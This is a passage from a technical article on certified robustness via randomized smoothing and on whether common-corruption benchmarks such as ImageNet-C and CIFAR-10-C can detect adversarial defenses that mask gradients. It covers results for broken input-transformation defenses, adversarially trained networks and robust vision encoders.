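With $p=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the guaranteed radius is about 0.23, the same as the radius predicted for the base classifier, because both calculations use a half-space with 1% of the noise beyond it. The prediction could fail if the base classifier's boundary was curved, but the voting classifier's guarantee holds for any boundary, because every other shape leaves the winner with at least as many votes as a half-space does.

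The small ball of errors shows why the guarantee for $g$ doesn't apply to the base classifier $f$. An attacker who moves the image to the centre of the ball fools $f$. But $g$ relies on the labels $f$ gives to noisy copies of that image. Nearly all of those copies lie about 5.5 away, outside the ball, so $f$ labels them correctly and $g$ returns the right answer. Cohen and colleagues note that $f$ may lack the robustness they prove for $g$. They contrast their method with work such as Ford and colleagues', which proposes a relationship between noise robustness and adversarial robustness in the same network.

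With more than two classes, the radius depends on the winner's share $p_A$ and the runner-up's share $p_B$:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

If all the other votes go to the runner-up, this reduces to the simpler formula. Nobody can compute the shares exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. The sample size limits the certified radius even when every copy gets the same label, and certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 samples.

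"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" (2019) trained its base classifiers with noise augmentation, because a network that has seen only clean images may not label noisy ones correctly. Its ImageNet classifier for small radii was correct on 67% of clean images and certifiably correct on 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3.0, the highest certified accuracy was 12%.

The formula is still standard, and recent work has focused on the computation it requires. *RRISE* (2026) puts the original sampling procedure at more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images and trains a second network to predict the vote shares instead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation. It reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

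ImageNet-C contains one corrupted copy of each picture for each type and severity, and its score is an average over pictures, while smoothing needs a separate vote share for each picture. An average accuracy of 75% in noise could mean that 75% of the votes are right for every picture, or that nearly all the votes are right for three quarters of the pictures and almost none for the rest. Even with the separate vote shares for a defense, a tester could certify only a voting version of it, not the defended network itself. The proof also depends on the exact form of Gaussian noise, which is only one of the benchmark's 15 corruption types, so it does not cover blur, fog or JPEG compression.

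## Do defenses known to mask gradients show no gain in noise?

Ford and colleagues tested six ImageNet defenses that direct attacks had already defeated, and none improved accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise. This is the only published experiment to test a group of broken defenses this way. The half-space model predicts this result for a defense that does not move the decision boundary. But six known failures and one kind of noise are weak support for using this test on new defenses.

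### The six defenses

All six alter the picture before a classifier labels it. They differ in why an ordinary attack fails against them.

| Defense | What it does to the picture | Attack that broke it | Kind of obfuscated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds pixel values to a coarser scale | BPDA | Shattered |
| JPEG compression | Compresses and decompresses it | BPDA | Shattered |
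| Total variance minimization | Drops random pixels and rebuilds a smooth picture | BPDA and EOT | Shattered and stochastic |
| Pixel deflection | Replaces random pixels with nearby ones, then removes noise | BPDA | Shattered and stochastic |
| Random resizing and padding | Rescales it and adds a border at random | EOT | Stochastic |
| Representation-guided denoiser | Cleans it with a trained network | Ordinary PGD | None |

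Ford and colleagues say that all of these methods cause "vanishing gradients". A year earlier, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had published a taxonomy that used this term for defenses with very long computations, such as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, neither of which was in the experiment. The looser wording barely affects the argument, since corruption scores are computed without gradients.

Unlike the other five defenses in the experiment, the denoiser does not mask gradients. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked it and pixel deflection with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, smaller than the budgets considered in the original papers. Accuracy fell to 0% for both. Pixel deflection required BPDA, but unmodified PGD worked on the denoiser because it is a differentiable network with no random step. The denoiser's developers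 had used too weak an attack, which assumed that the attacker did not know the defense was there.

The masking was sometimes deliberate. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018) proposed total variance minimization as a defense and attributed the defense's strength to its non-differentiability and randomness.

### The experiment

Ford and colleagues ran ten trials for each point on their curves and plotted the standard deviation. They published the defenses' results as a plot, without a table of accuracies. For comparison, they included an ImageNet network they had trained with noise augmentation, drawing the noise scale for each training image at random between 0 and 0.4.

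The comparison network shows how much room for improvement there was. On the Gaussian noise corruption of ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities, it classified 67.5% of pictures correctly, against 40.3% for the same kind of network without noise augmentation. (Both figures come from noise applied directly in memory, not from the compressed public files.)

A truly robust defense should also show a visible gain in noise, at least if the boundary is roughly flat. Suppose the boundary depends equally on $k$ pixel values. An attacker who may change each value by $\epsilon$ can move the picture $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$ towards the boundary, so a defense that withstands every such attack must keep the boundary at least that far away. Inception v3, which Ford and colleagues trained on ImageNet, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. With a budget of 4/255, the required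 distance is about 8.1 if every value counts and about 0.8 if only 1% of them do. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.4$ typically moves the picture only 0.4 towards the boundary. It would practically never cause an error at a distance of 8.1, and would cause one about 2% of the time at 0.8. Real boundaries are not this simple, but a complete lack of gain in noise is very hard to reconcile with the robustness a defense's developers claimed.

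The denoiser did not do better in noise, although it is one of several defenses among the six that are meant to clean pictures and so might have been expected to improve whatever their adversarial robustness. One likely reason is that its designers aimed it at a different kind of noise. *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues, 2019) describes it as producing the inverse of adversarial noise and adding that to the picture to correct it.

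### What the researchers recommended

Ford and colleagues conclude that the developers of these defenses could have discovered the problem by running the same test. They recommend that papers on defenses report results on common corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C alongside robust accuracy. They also recommend that readers be "highly skeptical" of a defense that claims only norm-bounded robustness and cannot show any robustness to other image changes.

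Part of Ford and colleagues' case is practical. They think the difficulty of measuring adversarial robustness had already done damage. Of the hundreds of defense papers published since 2014, they knew of only one, by Mądry and colleagues, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

They also argue that a varied set of corruptions exposes failures that a norm-bounded attack would miss. Their example is the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which was 55.3% accurate on the most severe contrast corruption, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. They also point out that a model that errs on randomly corrupted images is already insecure, however it performs under PGD. This last argument is a good reason to care about corruptions, but it does not help decide whether a particular claim of robust accuracy is true.

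The recommendation became narrower within months. The January 2019 preprint names ImageNet-C in its abstract. Ford and colleagues published a later version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that year, with Gilmer now as first author. Its abstract instead proposes "test error in noisy image distributions" as a tractable measure for defenses to consider. This wording fits the evidence better, because the experiment on the six defenses used only Gaussian noise.

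Some researchers went further in 2019 and argued that the field's idea of robustness was too narrow. They saw adversarial examples as the worst case of a general weakness, which is that networks rely on superficial regularities in their training images and lose accuracy when those regularities change. A network can reach about 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail that looks like featureless grey to a person. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to changes in such detail but more sensitive to smooth, large-scale changes such as fog, so it may only replace one set of superficial cues with another. The researchers wanted harder, more diverse test sets and less focus on small gradient-based perturbations. If the researchers are right, corruption benchmarks are worth reporting even if they detect gradient masking poorly.

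### How much six failures can show

The experiment estimates how often a broken defense shows no gain in noise. Judging a new defense broken on that basis also requires knowing how often a genuinely robust defense shows no gain. The ImageNet experiment included no robust defense because, Ford and colleagues explain, no openly available ImageNet model was robust enough. Their comparison network had trained on Gaussian noise, the same kind used in the test, so its good result shows that a gain was possible but not that adversarial robustness would produce one. For evidence of that, they had to rely on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which differs in both dataset and architecture.

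Noise tests give a clear false alarm on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Adversarial training did make Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network robust to small l-infinity perturbations, but in Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, Ford and colleagues measured 78.2% accuracy for this network and 96.9% for an ordinary one. The cause seems to be a strategy that works only on this dataset. Nearly all MNIST pixel values are close to 0 or 1, and the network learned to treat values below about 0.5 as black and those above it as white. An attacker who may change each value by at most 0.3, the usual limit on MNIST, cannot push such a pixel across the middle. Gaussian noise of the same scale is unbounded and pushes about 5% of the pixels across, or around 37 of the 784 in each picture.

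Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, found the same pattern over 15 corruptions of the digits. An ordinary network averaged 91.2% accuracy, and five defended networks averaged between 77.6% and 82.5%. The brightness corruption, which can lift the dark background past the threshold, reduced the accuracy of three adversarially trained networks to 45%, 31% and 10%, while the ordinary one stayed at 97%. Mu and Gilmer count this in the benchmark's favour, because it detects defenses that have overfitted to one norm. That is fair if the benchmark is meant to test whether a network recognises digits in a sensible way, but as a test of whether robust accuracy within the stated budget is genuine, it gives the wrong result for Mądry and colleagues' network.

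The choice of defenses is another weakness. Ford and colleagues picked methods they already knew to be broken, so no one had to judge a defense before learning whether it worked. All six work on the input, and three come from the same paper on input transformations. None masks gradients through the way the network is trained. The group also leaves out thermometer encoding, PixelDefend and adversarial logit pairing, a broken defense that did make networks more robust to ordinary image damage. Even if the six had been a random sample of broken defenses, catching all six would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a test that misses almost four broken defenses in ten. The ten trials do not reduce this uncertainty, because they show how much the result for one defense varies between runs, and the uncertainty comes from the small number of defenses.

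Results in Gaussian noise also do not establish how the defenses would have scored on the full benchmark. Noise augmentation raised the ImageNet network's accuracy by 27 points on Gaussian noise but lowered it by 6 points on both fog and contrast. A defense could gain nothing in Gaussian noise and still improve on blur or pixelation, perhaps enough to raise its average over ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues recommended ImageNet-C but did not report scores on it for the six defenses that motivated the recommendation.

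### Later uses

Several developers of new defenses took up the idea in 2019. *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019) proposes networks in which many units are permanently switched off, and it cites Ford and colleagues for the principle that a successful defense should also cope with Gaussian noise. The test used 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that every model classified correctly without noise, so differences in clean accuracy could not affect the comparison. The ordinary network coped with noise up to a level of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Over the whole range, up to 32, the defended networks did far better. *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness* (2019) also cites the recommendation to use corruptions as a sanity check, and adds transfer attacks and other checks that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had suggested.

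Vaishnavi and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that redraws its input image, to protect classifiers without changing them. Their system resisted the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C better than adversarially trained classifiers did, and they took this as a sign of true adversarial robustness rather than gradient shattering. The inference would be sound if broken defenses never improved robustness to corruptions. The six failures support that assumption, but adversarial logit pairing is an exception, and a system that redraws its input might well remove ordinary noise while remaining vulnerable to an attacker.

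None of these results yet evaluates the corruption test itself. To evaluate it, someone would have to record each defense's corruption score first, then compare it with the result of an independent adaptive attack. No one seems to have done this, or to have repeated the experiment on a larger and more varied group of broken defenses.

General advice on evaluating defenses gave this test a modest role from the start. Carlini and colleagues, whose paper came out a month after the preprint and shares one author with it, suggest testing with common corruptions and Gaussian noise of increasing strength when a defense claims to improve robustness in general. They contrast such defenses with adversarial training, which targets one particular kind of attack. They also list random rotations and shifts, which a tester can search by brute force, so gradient masking cannot affect the result.

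Developers who worry specifically about masking usually test for it in other ways. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) uses "sanity checks" that include attacks with more steps, attacks with up to 1,000 random restarts, and a comparison with an attack that uses no gradients. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) runs a similar set of "sanity checks" and also raises the perturbation budget until robust accuracy falls almost to zero.

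## Does real adversarial robustness raise corruption scores?

Real adversarial robustness raises some corruption scores. Networks whose robustness has held up under independent attack usually classify noisy images better than ordinary networks do, but foggy or low-contrast images much worse. Their benchmark average can be higher or lower. In the corruption test, a missing gain counts as a warning sign that the robustness isn't genuine, which makes sense only for scores that genuine robustness would raise.

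Adversarial robustness does not by definition guarantee higher corruption scores, because common corruptions usually change an image far more than an attacker may. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 can change a CIFAR-10 image by an l2 distance of at most $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$, whereas Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ typically changes it by 5.54. In the half-space model, robustness to small changes still helps against this larger noise, because very little of the noise points towards the boundary. Fog lightens whole regions of a picture at once, and a large part of that change may point towards the boundary. If it does, moving the boundary slightly further away helps very little.

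### The 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10-C

Ford and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10-C. An ordinary network averaged 76.3% accuracy, and the adversarially trained network released by Mądry and colleagues averaged 80.9%. Two networks trained with noise augmentation averaged 81.2% (noise scales up to $\sigma=0.1$) and 74.7% (up to $\sigma=0.4$).

On these averages, robustness does seem to bring a gain of 4.6 points. The results for single corruptions look quite different. The table lists them in order of how much the adversarially trained network gained. (Speckle noise and Gaussian blur, two of the benchmark's extra types, take the place of Gaussian noise and frost.)

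| Corruption | Ordinary (%) | Adversarially trained (%) | Difference | Noise augmentation, σ = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | +29.1 | 79.6 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | +23.5 | 91.8 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | +19.0 | 91.1 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | +15.5 | 81.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | +11.3 | 89.0 |
| JPEG | 77.2 | 85.4 | +8.2 | 90.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | +6.8 | 74.2 |
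| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 82.8 | +2.9 | 77.2 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | −0.7 | 87.3 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | −0.7 | 71.6 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | −2.0 | 80.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8 | 81.8 | −3.0 | 82.2 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | −6.9 | 91.8 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | −15.2 | 58.9 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | −17.7 | 71.5 |

The adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary network on eight corruptions and worse on seven. Its higher average comes entirely from glass blur and the three kinds of noise. On the other eleven corruptions it averaged 1.5 points worse, so a benchmark with fewer kinds of noise would have shown a loss.

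The difference in clean accuracy explains many of the smaller losses. The ordinary network classified about 95% of undamaged test images correctly and the adversarially trained one 87.3%, a gap of nearly 8 points. The adversarially trained network had a smaller drop from its clean accuracy than the ordinary one on every corruption except contrast and fog. Whether robustness helps with brightness or defocus blur therefore depends on whether one measures accuracy on the corrupted images or the drop from clean accuracy. The two scores Hendrycks and Dietterich defined for ImageNet-C differ in the same way.

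The adversarially trained network is weak on contrast and fog by either measure, and the weakness grows with severity. At the mildest level of each, it trailed the ordinary network by about 8 points, roughly its deficit on clean images. At the severest level, it trailed by 30 points on contrast and by 32 on fog, where it scored 44.2% against 76.6%. Noise augmentation did even more damage here. The network trained on noise up to $\sigma=0.1$, which had the highest average of the four, fell to 19.4% on the severest contrast change, where random guessing scores 10%.

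The networks also rank slightly differently by average corruption score than by robustness to an attack. Noise augmentation protects less well against PGD than adversarial training does, but on CIFAR-10-C the network trained on weaker noise did 0.3 points better than the adversarially trained one.

### An explanation from spatial frequency

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues used spatial frequency to investigate why the same kind of training helps with noise and hurts with fog. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves make up edges, texture and other fine detail.

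For each corruption $C$, they subtracted the clean image $X$ from the corrupted image $C(X)$ and measured how strongly each frequency appears in the difference. Photographs are mostly low-frequency. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, which makes it high-frequency by comparison. Blurring removes fine detail, so the difference also has a relatively large high-frequency part. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency.

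Contrast is the easiest case to work out by hand. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel value towards the picture's average value $\bar{X}$. If $k$ is the fraction of contrast that remains, then, ignoring rounding and clipping,

$$C(X)-X=-(1-k)\,(X-\bar{X})$$

The change is a scaled-down negative of the photograph. It has the same mix of frequencies, apart from the constant average, so it removes the most at the frequencies that are strongest in the photograph.

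Yin and colleagues then mapped each network's sensitivity to different frequencies. For each frequency, they added a single wave pattern with a fixed l2 length of 4 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error rate. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network and a network trained with noise augmentation were far more robust than the ordinary network at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones.

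A second experiment used random noise filtered to keep only some frequencies and rescaled to the same norm. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two. When it contained only high frequencies, the other two networks did far better. Since the noise differed only in frequency, frequency must explain the change in results.

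These experiments compare networks trained differently, so something other than frequency might still explain the results. Yin and colleagues addressed this by training a network behind a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail from its input images. Without any adversarial training, this network gained accuracy on noise and blur and lost accuracy on fog and contrast, the same pattern that adversarial training produces. It averaged 83% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 81% for the adversarially trained network. A network trained behind a high-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail, averaged 68% and lost the most on high-frequency corruptions.

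To compare corruptions on one scale, they defined the share of a corruption's energy that is high-frequency:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

Here $H$ is a filter that removes the lowest frequencies, and the energy of an image is the sum of its squared values. Adversarial training tended to help more on the CIFAR-10-C corruptions for which this share was higher.

Adversarial training probably has this effect because fine detail is faint in photographs. An attacker with a small budget can overwrite it completely but can hardly alter the broad areas of light and dark. A network trained against that attacker learns to rely on the broad areas, which fog and low contrast wash out. Consistent with this account, Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations that fool an ordinary network are mostly high-frequency, while those that fool an adversarially trained network are concentrated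 more at low frequencies.

They also report a limit to this explanation. They made "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption, and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns but less accurate on real fog. Two changes can therefore have the same frequencies and still affect a network differently. How the waves line up must matter too, since that is what distinguishes fog from fog noise. Frequency accounts for the broad pattern in the table above, but a tester can't use it to predict how a particular defense will do on a particular corruption.

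### How the training budget changes the result

Other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion from Ford and colleagues. For example, Rusak and colleagues (2020) found that several publicly released adversarially trained ImageNet networks were no better on ImageNet-C than ordinary ones. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion pointed out in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) that such comparisons used existing networks, with whatever perturbation budget their makers had chosen. They instead trained their own CIFAR-10 networks and varied the budget.

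| l-infinity budget in training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 74.5% |
| 1/255 | 82.7% |
| 8/255 | 73.8% |

Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 8 points, but the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 left it slightly below the ordinary network's. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the loss of accuracy on undamaged images, which grows with the budget. Beyond some point, that loss lowers accuracy on corrupted images more than the added robustness raises it. They conclude that the most adversarially robust network is not necessarily accurate on corrupted images.

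A tester who saw only the average corruption scores of 74.5% and 73.8% could not tell which network had no defense and which had been trained to withstand attacks at 8/255. The corruption score also doesn't rise steadily with the budget, so a higher score doesn't imply robustness at a larger budget.

Ford and colleagues had measured a gain of 4.6 points at the same budget of 8/255. Kireev and colleagues explain that they used a different network, ResNet-18, and different training settings. ResNet-18 is much smaller than the wide network Ford and colleagues used, and it may have lost more clean accuracy in becoming robust. Whatever the cause, whether corruption scores rise or fall at the standard budget depends on details unrelated to whether the robustness is genuine.

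The benefit also shrinks on larger images. Kireev and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth category of ImageNet, and tried many budgets for each method to find the best one.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity budget | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
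| Adversarial, l2 budget | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

Even with a tuned budget, adversarial training raised corruption scores by less than one point on ImageNet-100, compared with almost nine on CIFAR-10. These results give little reason to expect a robust ImageNet classifier to stand out on ImageNet-C.

Kireev and colleagues also asked why adversarial training beat noise augmentation, which reached 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C in their experiments. Noise augmentation minimizes an average loss over noisy copies of each image. Since nearly all the copies of an image with $n$ pixel values lie close to a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, the training objective is roughly

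$$\mathbb{E}_{\|\rho\|_2=\sigma\sqrt{n}}\big[L(\theta,x+\rho,y)\big]$$

Adversarial training with an l2 budget minimizes the worst loss in a ball around the image. Training on random noise lowers the average loss near the surface of a sphere, which does not ensure a low loss inside it. Kireev and colleagues trained a network on noise of $\sigma=0.05$ and measured its loss at noise scales from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the network handled weaker noise worse than the noise it had trained on. Adding noise to only half of the training images largely fixed this. The adversarially trained network in the same experiment had a budget of only $\epsilon=0.1$, while noise of $\sigma=0.05$ has a typical length of 2.8 on CIFAR-10.

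They also tested a simpler explanation, that the gain comes only from smaller gradients. For very small perturbations, both methods amount to penalizing large gradients, so they trained a network with that penalty alone. It reached 78.3%, compared with 83.4% for adversarial training with an l2 budget, so smaller gradients cannot explain the whole gain.

With its tuned budget, l2 adversarial training improved average accuracy in each of the benchmark's four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital). Fog and contrast were again the exceptions, with every method in the comparison doing worse on them than ordinary training. A smaller budget can produce a clear gain in the overall average, but it does not remove the weakness on low-frequency corruptions.

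### Digits, where robustness costs accuracy in noise

On photographs, a gain is most likely for noise. Even that gain isn't guaranteed, because the adversarially trained MNIST network is less accurate than an ordinary network in Gaussian noise, although it resists small l-infinity changes by treating each pixel value as either black or white. Ford and colleagues also tested both networks on three other kinds of random change.

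| Test on MNIST | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, p = 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise along the 100 main directions, σ = 0.3 | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Pepper noise, which overwrites about a fifth of the pixels at random, cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 98.4% to 27.5%, 54 points below the ordinary network's. Clean accuracy can't be the reason for this gap, since the two networks differ by less than one point on undamaged digits. A black-or-white threshold offers no protection against pixels that flip between black and white. That explains why the adversarially trained network gained nothing in pepper noise, but not why it did so much worse than the ordinary one. It must also have become more fragile in some other way.

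The fourth test adds noise only along the 100 directions in which the images of digits vary most. Its typical length is 3.0, compared with 8.4 for the Gaussian noise in the second test, yet it did far more harm to both networks. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 63.3%, versus 96.9% in the Gaussian noise. A short change can do a lot of damage when it lies in directions that matter for telling the digits apart. For the same reason, a robustness gain in Gaussian noise need not carry over to fog.

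Random warping, which shifts pixels smoothly around the image, is the only test in which adversarial training helped, raising the score by 3.7 points. The overall score still fell, which matches the lower averages that Mu and Gilmer found for defended networks on MNIST-C.

The MNIST result disproves the general claim that a genuinely robust network must do better in noise, but it is a poor guide to what a typical image classifier will do. Thresholding doesn't help with photographs, which contain every shade between black and white, and Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did better in noise.

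### Large vision encoders in 2026

The networks in the earlier studies are small by current standards. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) tested much larger ones. A multimodal language model describes pictures or answers questions about them. It contains a vision encoder, a network that converts the picture into numbers the language model can use. The encoder is usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures.

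Malik and colleagues fitted the open multimodal model LLaVA with either CLIP or one of several adversarially trained encoders. FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet while keeping their outputs close to the original's. AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L were adversarially trained from the start on web images and captions, and AdvXL-G was then adversarially trained further on ImageNet. FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdvXL-G were all trained with an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

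A strong attack with a budget of 8/255 confirmed that the encoders differ in robustness. The score was CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions people wrote for the same picture. Under attack, the model scored 1.6 with plain CLIP, 15.0 with Sim-CLIP, 17.9 with FARE, 45.3 with AdvXL-G and 53.1 with AdvXLCLIP-L. On clean pictures, CLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L scored almost the same, 121.3 and 120.3. These two encoders are also the same size, so they make an unusually fair pair for testing how robustness affects corruption results.

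The corruption tests used the 15 types from ImageNet-C. For each type, Malik and colleagues reported how much of the score a model lost between the mildest severity, $S_1$, and the most extreme, $S_5$:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{S_1-S_5}{S_1}\times 100$$

The table shows some of the drops for captioning, with the mean over all 15 types in the last row.

| Corruption | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXL-G | AdvXLCLIP-L |
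|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 27.9 | 31.2 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 48.6 | 51.8 |
| JPEG | 10.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 59.7 | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
| Mean of 15 types | 24.3 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 34.2 | 35.7 |

The pattern from CIFAR-10 reappears at this scale. AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L lost less than CLIP under Gaussian noise, glass blur and JPEG compression, but far more under fog and low contrast. On average, all four robust encoders lost more than CLIP, which has almost no adversarial robustness.

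The same comparison on two sets of questions about images showed smaller differences between the models. CLIP's mean drop was 12.7% on the first set and 12.5% on the second, while AdvXLCLIP-L's was 13.9% and 13.2%. The contrast corruption alone accounts for the gap, since AdvXLCLIP-L lost slightly less than CLIP on both sets when averaged over the other 14 corruptions.

Malik and colleagues describe their preferred encoders as superior to FARE and Sim-CLIP on all corruption types, but the claim fails for contrast, where FARE lost less than both AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L on all three tasks. A model could also have a small drop because it was poor throughout, since the drop ignores any harm that the mildest severity has already done. The robust encoders still do badly on contrast, because a drop of 95% leaves almost nothing of the caption score, wherever it started.

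FARE and Sim-CLIP are more troubling for the corruption test because they lost more than CLIP even in noise. Both began as CLIP and became much more robust to attack, so on photographs too, a network can gain adversarial robustness and become less stable in noise. Adversarial training may not be the cause, since fine-tuning only on ImageNet, a much narrower collection than the one CLIP learned from, could also have made the encoders less stable in general. Separating the two causes would require a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet in the same way but without attacks, which Malik and colleagues did not include.

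### Which gains to expect

If an image classifier is trained from scratch on photographs, adversarial robustness should most reliably raise its scores on noise that changes each pixel independently. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network improved by 15 to 24 points on such noise, and both the half-space model and the frequency analysis predict a gain. Gains on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression are also likely, though less theory supports them. Results on the other blurs vary with the network, and scores on fog and contrast should fall. A defense that improved on both fog and contrast would be unlike any adversarially trained network described here, and the gains would more likely come from something other than robustness, such as data augmentation.

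We can expect real adversarial robustness to raise a benchmark's average score only when the perturbation budget is small. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at about 1/255 should raise the average by several points. At 8/255 the average may rise or fall, and on ImageNet-sized images even a well-chosen budget may change it by less than a point. Most defenses claim robustness at 4/255 or 8/255, where a sound defense might leave the average unchanged.

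There is only weak reason to expect a defense built on a large pretrained encoder to raise corruption scores, even for noise. CLIP is already fairly stable under corruptions without any defense, and FARE and Sim-CLIP lost some of that stability while becoming harder to attack.

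## Can corruption scores rise without adversarial robustness?

Corruption scores can rise a long way without adversarial robustness. This is geometrically possible because random noise would almost never land in a small ball of errors close to a clean image, but in practice the gains have more ordinary causes. Data augmentation, larger networks and training with noise all improve results on ImageNet-C, and researchers who attacked some of the improved networks found little robustness. A higher corruption score therefore doesn't show by itself that a defense works.

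### Adversarial logit pairing

An early example is adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a defense that trains a network to produce similar outputs for an image and an adversarial version of it. Other researchers had already bypassed ALP, but Hendrycks and Dietterich thought it might still help against ordinary damage. They tested a publicly available ResNet-50 fine-tuned with ALP on Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and 200 categories. ALP cut the average rate at which the network's predictions changed under small disturbances by 41% and the reshuffling of its five most likely labels by 40%.

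These figures measure the stability of predictions, not accuracy on ImageNet-C. They come from Tiny ImageNet-P, part of a second benchmark in the same paper. Each test item in this benchmark is a sequence of more than 30 frames made from one picture, which may slide sideways a pixel at a time, tilt, brighten or receive faint noise. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is

$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big(f\big(x^{(i)}_j\big)\neq f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\Big)$$

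The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they agree. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 neighbouring pairs, so three label changes give a flip probability of 10%, and a 41% reduction would lower it to 5.9%. For noise, each later frame is instead compared with the clean first frame. When the picture gradually changes size, an ordinary ResNet-18's label changes in 15.6% of neighbouring pairs.

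This formula doesn't include the true label $y$, so a network that answered "toaster" for every frame would get a perfect score of zero while misclassifying nearly every picture. Stability and accuracy can also move in opposite directions in ordinary networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adding batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, made the older network VGG-19 more accurate on corrupted images but less stable on ImageNet-P. So we can't infer from ALP's stability that it would have done well on ImageNet-C.

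*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) loses this distinction by citing the ALP result as a gain on Tiny ImageNet-C, which is the accuracy benchmark. The result still counts against the corruption test, because ALP improved stability under noise, blur, weather and digital changes. A tester who had used ImageNet-P as the sanity check would have passed a broken defense.

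### Gains from training data and larger networks

Many methods that aren't adversarial defenses raise ImageNet-C scores. One is training on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which an algorithm has repainted each photograph in another artistic style. The repainting destroys the original textures, so a network has to rely more on shape. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylized pictures had an mCE of 69.3, down from 76.7.

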